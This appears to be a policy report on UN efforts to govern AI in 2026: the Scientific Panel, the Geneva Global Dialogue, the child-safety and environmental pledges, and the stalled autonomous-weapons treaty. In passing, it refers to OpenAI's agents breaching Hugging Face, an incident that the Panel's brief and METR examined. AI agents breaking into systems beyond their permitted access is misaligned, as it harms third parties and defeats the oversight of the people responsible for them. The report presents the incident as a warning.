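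The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* found this awkward for a body that warns about the power of rich countries and technology firms. It also described how other scientific committees handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and a standing committee of the UN's climate panel reviews declarations in confidence.

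None of this shows that a company or donor changed any of the text. The first report criticizes the industry in many places, and the brief treats OpenAI's failure as a warning to the whole world. But outsiders can't easily check members' promises without public declarations, and publishing them would take the Panel very little effort.

### Two other scientific assessments

In 2023, Guterres had cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a possible model. The Scientific Panel more closely resembles the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. Countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned the report, and its second edition came out on 3 February 2026, one day before Guterres presented his list.

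| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | The UN General Assembly | Member governments, which help to choose the questions | Countries at the 2023 summit |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Who approves the text | The 40 members | Experts write the reports; governments review drafts and approve the summaries | The experts who write it |
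| Timing | Every year, plus briefs | Every six to seven years | One edition in 2025 and one in 2026 |

Government approval slows the IPCC down, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily dismiss it later, whereas any government can say that it never agreed to the Scientific Panel's findings. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

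For AI, the richer countries were probably right. If governments had to approve each summary, American or Chinese delegates could delay or soften findings about their own companies, and the summaries would be out of date before they appeared.

Access to data is a harder problem for both AI assessments than for the IPCC. Scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. Neither group of AI experts can demand internal test results. For the September brief, the Panel used what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, together with an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The brief might not exist if OpenAI had said nothing and Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

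### Whether the world needed another panel

The Scientific Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* overlap a good deal. Both review existing research on what AI can do and how it could go wrong, and neither makes policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 safety report, so the Panel does not offer greater technical depth. The same person leads both, which may prevent some repeated work but gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read about AI.

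The Panel's official reply is that it offers continuing assessments, "unlike one-off reports". This is a poor answer because the rival report already has a second edition. The Panel's broader scope is a better one, since it includes farming, schools, children's rights and languages that AI handles badly. For many governments, these are more pressing than the behaviour of frontier models.

The Scientific Panel's greatest strength is its mandate from all UN members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but most countries had no adviser of their own. The Scientific Panel reports to a meeting where every government has a seat, including those that cannot afford their own experts. This gives their diplomats a reason to read its work, though ministers may not.

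The complaint that the Panel is too slow is partly justified. Its next yearly report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold in a year. Thematic briefs can fill part of the gap between reports, and the first came out about two months after the events it described.

The greater danger may be that the Panel works too fast. Its members planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publishing their first report, and they released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke warns that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. A serious mistake in a brief would give governments that dislike the Panel an easy reason to ignore it.

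The Panel's most important shortage is evidence from inside frontier AI companies, and its universal mandate also helps least with this. Most of these companies are in the United States, whose government could require them to share more with independent scientists but voted against the Panel.

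## Running the Global Dialogue and seeking pledges from companies

The Scientific Panel writes its yearly report for the Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. Guterres launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and opened its first session in Geneva on 6 July 2026. In Geneva he also asked companies for pledges on child safety and on AI's environmental impact.

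### How the Dialogue works

At the launch, Guterres listed the Dialogue's goals as safe AI grounded in international law, open innovation, and "interoperability" between national rules. Interoperability, a word delegates in Geneva used constantly, means that countries keep their own laws but align them enough that a company that has satisfied one regulator does not have to start again with the next. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, gave a simpler reason for the Dialogue in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), saying that AI was too important to leave to "a privileged few".

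The Assembly's President appoints two ambassadors to co-chair each session. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who spent six months consulting governments and others. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat.

Speakers had to sign up in advance. In the government plenary, each country got three minutes, while heads of state and speakers for groups of countries got five, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening. The microphone switched off automatically when time ran out. Companies, academics and civil society groups could speak in the thematic sessions and in a separate plenary, and their senior staff could apply to co-chair a thematic session with ministers.

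The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, because states had left military uses to other talks. But Guterres told delegates that "AI does not respect that line", and Iceland's president and Iraq's communications minister also raised AI in weapons.

Governments could not adopt anything in Geneva, because the founding resolution leaves any "common understandings" to the second session.

### Two days in Geneva

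More than 3,000 people attended the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They included over 60 ministers, delegations from 163 countries, and people from more than 1,000 companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations. Guterres said in his speech that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but about 30 of them sent no delegation.

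The organisers had divided the agenda into four themes:

- the effects of AI on society, the economy and culture
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. In them, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) from the Washington think tank Brookings.

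The speeches followed the same pattern. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's said that poor countries had to meet the same high standards as rich ones without the electricity, computing power or skills they needed, and so had to either accept dangerous risks or fall behind. Uganda's said that Africa had less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that by his company's measure, 27% of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 15% in the developing world, and that the gap was widening. All four spoke on the second day, which is covered in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript.

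A few delegations made specific proposals. Bahrain said it was leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty. Chile wanted a network of regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out AI systems under common rules. Zimbabwe suggested that countries recognise each other's ethics standards. The session had no procedure for taking up these ideas. The co-chairs closed the government plenary for lack of time and apologised to the delegations still waiting to speak. Governments could email their statements for publication on the website.

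The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

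Probably no government would disagree with anything on this list. It also leaves out the testing of frontier AI, even though most non-government groups had ranked safety first and Tammsaar said at the close that delegates had discussed a shared minimum baseline for testing. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) therefore overstates the outcome in its headline. Many speakers called for such a system, but the conference itself adopted no position.

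### The United States and China

Both leading AI powers took part, but neither appears to have sent a minister. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States, mostly about getting more people to use AI. On safety, she said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up. The transcript of her statement ends mid-sentence, presumably because she reached her three-minute limit.

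Her position left little room for common rules but did not rule out all cooperation. A month earlier, a State Department official had opposed global AI standards but seen value in coordinating on actual harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in the session on gaps between countries. He supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and defended each country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China had sent Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu to the New York launch. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he called the new bodies a significant step forward.

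That summer the United States and China put more effort into their own projects than into the Dialogue. In late June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI at a Washington summit about technology supply chains. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues report doubts about how much either project offers, but both gave governments something to sign, unlike the Dialogue. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, had just joined the American supply-chain initiative, and its vice-president mentioned this in his Geneva speech.

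### What Guterres asked for

Guterres opened the session by warning about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it, and AI-generated lies. He said that humanity could not vibe-code its future, a reference to letting AI write software without checking it closely. He then named four priorities. The requests below come from the text published by the United Nations. The child safety pledge has its own line here, though he placed it under safety.

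| Priority | What he asked for | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of frontier AI | Common baselines, and common ways to evaluate and verify risks | No baseline, deadline or body to write one |
| Safety of children | Companies follow the three rules of an AI Child Safety Pledge | Specific duties, but voluntary and without a named inspector |
| Red lines | Humans make the high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, and answer for them | Clear enough for a government to put into law |
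| Capacity | States support a network of training centres and a global fund | No amount and no date |
| Transparency | Companies publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their AI and use only renewable power by 2030 | Measurable and dated, but voluntary |

Of Guterres's requests, the one on frontier AI was the most relevant to the dangers the Scientific Panel had just described, but also among the vaguest. He wanted systems with global reach to meet standards "worthy of global trust", which a company could claim to do already. He had a good reason to let others define the standards, since governments would have to agree on them. But no group in the Dialogue is drafting baseline standards, so nobody is responsible for producing them.

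The red line on human decisions is firmer. El Salvador's vice-president told the session that his country's courts had already ruled that AI can't replace human judgment where fundamental rights are at stake. But it is hard to define a human decision. A judge who approves a computer's recommendation in ten seconds has formally decided, and Guterres gave no test for distinguishing that from real judgment.

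### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The pledge has three rules, which apply to any AI system that children can reach:

- **Prove it is safe.** Before releasing such a system, a company must test it for dangers to children in particular and accept independent oversight.
- **Zero tolerance for sexual abuse.** A company must prevent its AI from making sexual images of children, and must find, report and delete any that appear.
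- **Never leave a child in crisis alone.** If a child seems distressed, the system has to break off and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

Parts of the pledge Guterres sought had precedents. The demand for independent testing follows a joint UN statement on AI and children's rights, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Large companies had already accepted much of the rule on sexual images. In April 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed two nonprofit groups' principles against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024). The testing and crisis rules go further, so whether the pledge adds anything depends more on them.

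Guterres named no companies that had agreed to his pledge, whereas the 2024 principles came with a list of them. There appears to be no public list of signatories to the pledge, though a company could have agreed privately. It is also unclear who was meant to sign. All three rules concern what companies and their systems must do, but Johnson reported for the UN's own news service that Guterres had called on nations to adopt the pledge. The difference matters because a company can change its product the same week it signs, while a government that adopts the pledge still has to pass a law or persuade its companies.

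Brad Smith spoke on the main stage the day after Guterres announced the pledge. He said AI governance had not kept pace with AI and called the UN indispensable, but he didn't mention the pledge or the environmental initiative. Companies were willing to join other kinds of UN projects. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Google and Anthropic sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU helped launch four days before the Dialogue opened. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, most of whom are potential customers for these companies.

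The crisis rule would be the easiest for outsiders to check. A researcher can pose as a distressed 13-year-old, record what a chatbot does, and publish the results. But a chatbot can follow the rule only if it can tell that a user is a child and has a crisis line to connect the child to, which many countries lack. The rule on sexual images is harder to check from outside, because in many countries prompting a model to make such images is a crime.

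The testing rule is the most demanding and the least developed. Guterres compared it to the rule for medicines, which must be proven safe before they reach a child. But medicines have standard trials and a regulator that can refuse approval, while the pledge has no standard test, pass mark or named overseer. Unlike a pill, a chatbot can discuss almost anything, and its developer changes it every few months, so a company would have to repeat the tests with each new version.

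National law can already make companies change what they do, but nobody has yet shown that the pledge has done so. Indonesia's minister told the session that platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months under a regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk services. However, the regulation covers online platforms in general, and the deactivations do not prove that children are safer.

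### The environmental appeal

Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June 2026, in a speech at London Climate Action Week. He wanted companies to measure and disclose their AI's carbon pollution, water use and land use (St. John, 2026). He also wanted them to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. In Geneva he said that by then data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries.

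The idea came from a UN University study of AI's environmental costs. One aim was to make companies' figures comparable, according to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). But the launch announcement includes no common method, reporting form or auditor, and without a common method the figures will not be comparable. One company might count only the water that cools its servers, while another adds the water used by the power stations that supply its electricity. Companies that run AI alongside ordinary cloud services also have to decide how much of a building's footprint to attribute to AI.

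The renewable energy target has a similar weakness. A company can buy enough renewable energy certificates to match a year's electricity use and call its data centre renewable, even if the building runs on gas at night. Matching renewable supply to demand hour by hour is much harder and more expensive. Guterres did not say which method he meant, and companies are likely to prefer the cheaper one.

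Two weeks after the launch, he said in Geneva that "a few companies have taken first steps". He did not name them or describe the steps, so nobody can confirm his claim or tell whether the companies acted because of him. As with the child safety pledge, there appears to be no public record of who has complied. This is strange for an initiative about transparency, and the UN could easily fix it by publishing a page that lists each major developer and what it has disclosed.

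The environmental appeal is more likely than the child-safety appeal to produce evidence. A company that discloses its environmental figures gives others a document to examine, and local authorities can demand the same figures before they approve a data centre. A company can say it tested a chatbot for child safety without publishing anything.

### Is it only talk?

The first session supports a strong case against the Dialogue. The process was meant to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, but the session produced a summary of points that hardly anyone disputes. Iceland's president warned at the session that "principles without practice can inspire false comfort". South Centre, the developing countries' think tank, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue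 on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), but the session could provide neither.

Jaan Tallinn, the Advisory Body member who funds work on AI risk, complained more sharply on the closing panel that AI was already changing every quarter and would soon change every month, which is a problem if governance moves once a year. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents soon illustrated his point. Experts were discussing it at a Brookings meeting by 23 July, more than nine months before the Dialogue's next session.

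Supporters reply that the 118 countries left out of the main AI initiatives outside the UN now have somewhere to speak. Tanner and colleagues report that more than one expert at the Brookings meeting saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the developing world to shape global AI governance. The session also brought out a disagreement that a meeting of rich countries would probably have missed. Most governments care more about getting AI than about restraining it, so anyone who wants a global safety agreement will have to offer them something.

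A forum can also be useful without making decisions if governments copy each other's work. The Dutch minister described a public register of about 1,500 algorithms used by nearly 350 government bodies, and offered it for others to adapt. Namibia's minister wanted a shared but flexible framework that small states could use for their own laws. If Namibia adopted something like the Dutch register, that would be a real result, though a summary could not show it. There is no evidence yet that Namibia has done so.

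On balance, the critics are right about the Geneva session, but it is weak evidence about the forum itself. Governments had decided in August 2025 that the first meeting would end with a summary, so its failure to produce rules was expected. The speeches showed that most governments want a forum, but not that the two countries that matter most for frontier AI will accept any limits there.

### What New York would have to deliver

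The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At the close of the Geneva session, Tammsaar repeated a challenge to arrive in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments", which is a fair standard for judging the second session.

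The "common understandings" would answer the charge of empty talk if they contained at least one commitment specific enough for a government to break, such as requiring developers to report serious accidents and sharing the reports with other states. Another general statement about promise, gaps, rights and cooperation would support the charge. The understandings could also set a timetable. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap for turning the Dialogue's priorities into a sequence of steps.

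The company pledges need signatures and an outside check. Signatures from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic and one published round of independent tests would be more useful than promises from a hundred small firms to do their best. Without those signatures and tests, the UN should stop presenting the pledges as achievements.

The United States and China would also have to agree to something specific, and child protection looks like the easiest subject to start with. The United States belongs to the G7, whose leaders called in June for coordinated action against AI-generated child abuse material, and Strickland mentioned protecting children in her Geneva statement. An agreement limited to that subject would show that the two countries can reach agreement in this forum, though it would not make frontier AI safe.

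The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but experts at the Brookings meeting understood that its current mandate covers only one more session. The General Assembly can decide whether the Dialogue continues after that when it reviews the Compact.

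## Seeking a ban on autonomous weapons

Guterres wanted governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. This was his most specific request on AI, and its deadline fell within his term. Governments missed the deadline, and at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they could not agree even to start negotiating.

### What he wanted to prohibit

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon picks its own targets and applies force "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs", in the words of Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because the pilot picks the target. It becomes autonomous if its software can pick out and strike a vehicle after the enemy has jammed the pilot's signal. Some older weapons also meet the definition, such as the guns on many warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically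 because a sailor would react too slowly.

Guterres wanted a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an arrangement diplomats call the "two-tier approach". The prohibition would apply to lethal weapons that work without human control or oversight and that armies cannot use in line with international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. For all other autonomous weapons, he wanted limits on where, when and for how long an army may use them, what they may hit and how much force they may apply. A person would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

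The boundary between the two groups is open to dispute. No government is likely to admit that its own weapons cannot comply with the laws of war, so a state could accept the prohibition and claim that it covers none of its weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for those laws, has a clearer test. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict. Guterres moved closer to this position in August 2026, when he and the ICRC described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line in a joint appeal. They did not call for a blanket ban, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

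Accounts differ on how much armies already use such weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, stated as fact that countries were using them. PBS reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said in November that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few cases. Such use is hard to confirm partly because someone who examines a wrecked drone often can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face the same problem.

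### How 2026 became the deadline

Guterres was more cautious in official documents than in speeches. In his disarmament agenda of May 2018, *Securing Our Common Future*, he offered to help governments work out new measures, either political or legally binding, to keep humans in control of the use of force. That November he told a technology conference in Lisbon that international law should ban autonomous weapons, which he had already called morally repugnant.

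He asked for less in December 2021, when he addressed a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Guterres encouraged them to agree on an ambitious plan for restricting the use of "certain types" of these weapons. The members gave their expert group ten more days of meetings.

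In July 2023, Guterres recommended in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That October, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The CCW's next review conference was due in 2026, which was also Guterres's last year in office.

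Three years can be enough time to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines in about a year, and the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs in slightly longer. But no major military power could block the result of those talks, and most of those powers never joined the treaties.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, on a proposal led by Austria. In the committee debate, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Assembly asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report back, but did not open negotiations.

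His report, published in August 2024, contained 58 submissions from states or groups of states. Campaigners counted 47 of them as favouring prohibition or regulation, a category that includes both governments that want a sweeping ban and others that would accept a few safeguards. Many governments and campaign groups complained that the CCW's experts had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

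In December 2024 the Assembly responded by setting up consultations in New York, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described as a new forum. They were the first UN talks on the subject open to every state, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty. In May 2025, 96 states attended, about half of the UN's members. Stop Killer Robots urged governments to meet in New York again and aim for treaty negotiations in 2026.

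Governments took a more modest course in their 2025 resolution, a little over a year before the deadline. They encouraged "further exchanges" without scheduling any, and asked the CCW's members to finish their draft elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this extremely disappointing.

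Each year the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes before the full Assembly. The totals below list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The Assembly's 2025 figures come from the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
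| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons at the committee stage, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Small changes in these totals mean little, because they depend on which delegations are in the room. Support has been overwhelming since 2023. The important change was that the United States, after voting for the first two resolutions, joined Russia in voting against the third.

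Voting for one of these resolutions was not a promise to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The gap between 98 and 163 suggests that many governments were comfortable voting for a text that expressed concern but committed them to nothing, although part of the gap may reflect UN members that do not belong to the CCW and had no say at its conference.

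### The dispute over where to negotiate

The CCW has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of this forum argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries that build them, and that those countries will only negotiate where they have a veto. In 1995 the CCW's members did agree to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

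It has produced very little since. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, states that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair, because CCW members agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions, though those rules deal with what weapons leave behind rather than the weapons themselves.

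The General Assembly, by contrast, can open treaty negotiations by a vote. Its disarmament committee votes regularly; of the 63 texts it adopted in 2025, 49 went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations. The Assembly used this route for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Diplomats finished that treaty within months, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Advocates of the Assembly route reply that a treaty can influence countries that stay outside it. The mine and cluster bomb treaties made those weapons disreputable, and many banks and manufacturers stopped dealing with them. A treaty on autonomous weapons may have less influence, because autonomy is mostly software. An army can add it to an ordinary drone with an update, and outsiders would struggle to identify violations to condemn. Even the mine treaty has weakened, as five European countries close to Russia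 decided in 2025 to leave it because they wanted mines for their own defence.

Guterres set a deadline of 2026 but left the choice of forum to governments. In 2025 he said the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction", and supporters of that year's resolution quoted the remark in their text. His encouragement was reasonable, since the experts were making progress on a draft. But the deadline was realistic only in a forum where no country had a veto, and he did not press governments to use one.

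### Where governments stand

Russia has voted against the Assembly's resolutions every year. It argues that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right about the law, which applies to every weapon. But the law also applied to blinding lasers, and governments still found it useful to ban those explicitly. A specific rule settles in advance whether a weapon may be used, which each army would otherwise decide for itself, in secret and during a war.

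The United States prefers voluntary standards. Under President Biden, it promoted a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither the policy nor the declaration requires a person to approve each attack. Under President Trump, the United States has opposed binding rules more openly.

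China has said for years that it could support a ban, but only on a very narrowly defined class of weapons. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible for a person to stop, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn and expand their own abilities in ways humans do not expect. Armies have little reason to want a weapon they cannot stop, so a ban on these terms would affect almost no real projects. China abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

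**India** voted against that first resolution and abstained on the next. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW. **Israel** abstained in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), and voted against in 2025. Israel, Russia and the United States were the three countries that opposed a binding treaty at the 2026 conference, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). Campaigners often cite Israel's use of AI in Gaza as proof that a treaty is urgent. The best-known systems there reportedly recommended targets for officers to approve, which would put the systems outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however little time the officers took.

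The treaty's most active supporters in 2026 were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decision-makers. A commander can stand trial for ordering an unlawful attack, but it is unclear who is responsible when a program selects the wrong target. They and other supporters also worry that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start and will spread to armed groups. None of the seven is a leading developer of the weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty, which limits their bargaining power.

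### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026, when its 128 members agreed on a text. The text defined lethal autonomous weapons and was a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

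Guterres continued to press the issue that autumn. He briefly mentioned "killer robots" in his final General Assembly address and sent a video message to the review conference for its opening on 16 November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023 he had wanted the negotiations finished by this point.

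*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. It comes from the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol to the CCW by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, objections had left all the important words in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

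On Friday supporters began to make concessions. They accepted first a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, and by about two o'clock on Saturday morning a commitment only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. The conference ended shortly before five.

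Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and its members will then decide whether to make it binding. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) had reported on Friday that negotiators were already considering a non-binding deal. Some accounts blame only Russia, while others also blame the United States. Both governments opposed a binding mandate, but the objections recorded in the last hours came mainly from Russia.

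### What exists instead of a treaty

Guterres's deadline has passed, and governments have not agreed on a treaty, begun negotiating one, or decided to hold negotiations. ABC News described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which is more lenient than the 2023 appeal, but governments missed that deadline too.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, still defended the result as a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. One real change is that the experts, who previously had to draft elements of an instrument, must now draft the instrument itself. But the group still works by consensus, so Russia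 or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026.

The years of campaigning did narrow the disagreement among everyone else. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, and the mix of prohibitions and regulations has become the standard proposal. Guterres deserves some of the credit. The 2025 resolution, for example, mentions his call for such a treaty. But campaigners and a few governments were pressing for rules before he took office, and Austria did most of the work in the Assembly. There is no sign so far that his appeals have led any army to cancel or restrict a weapon.

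The supporters' remaining option is to negotiate outside the CCW, without the countries that blocked them. They have the votes in the General Assembly to start, if enough of the 98 states are willing to offend the United States and Russia.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Guterres also said, in a June 2024 message to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, that all countries must agree that humans, not machines or algorithms, make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He repeated this to the Security Council in September 2025.

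More of the major powers have accepted this demand than his proposal for a treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and France stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. These were political statements with no means of verification. They were also easy to make, because a leader has little reason to hand over the power to start a nuclear war to a machine.

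The harder problem is the information that reaches the leader. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had believed the computer, humans would still have made the final decision, but on false information and with only minutes to think. An AI system that filters warnings or recommends a response could create the same danger even if it complied fully with Guterres's demand.

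In 2025, Mexico and other states proposed a non-binding resolution to keep human control of nuclear weapon systems. The UN's First Committee adopted it, expressing concern that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

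## The final General Assembly address of September 2026

Guterres gave his tenth and last address at the opening of the General Debate on 22 September 2026, two months before the weapons conference failed in Geneva. He asked the countries that lead in AI to share what they know about its dangers, and all governments to prepare for limits on how fast the technology advances.

### The press conference on 16 September

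Guterres had made many of the same points to reporters six days earlier. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues, and named runaway AI as an existential threat alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) quotes his warning against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", in which each developer cuts back on precautions because its rivals are doing the same.

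President Trump had just played down the risk, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that development needed to slow, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg distanced himself from the idea and said that every company has to make its own technology safe.

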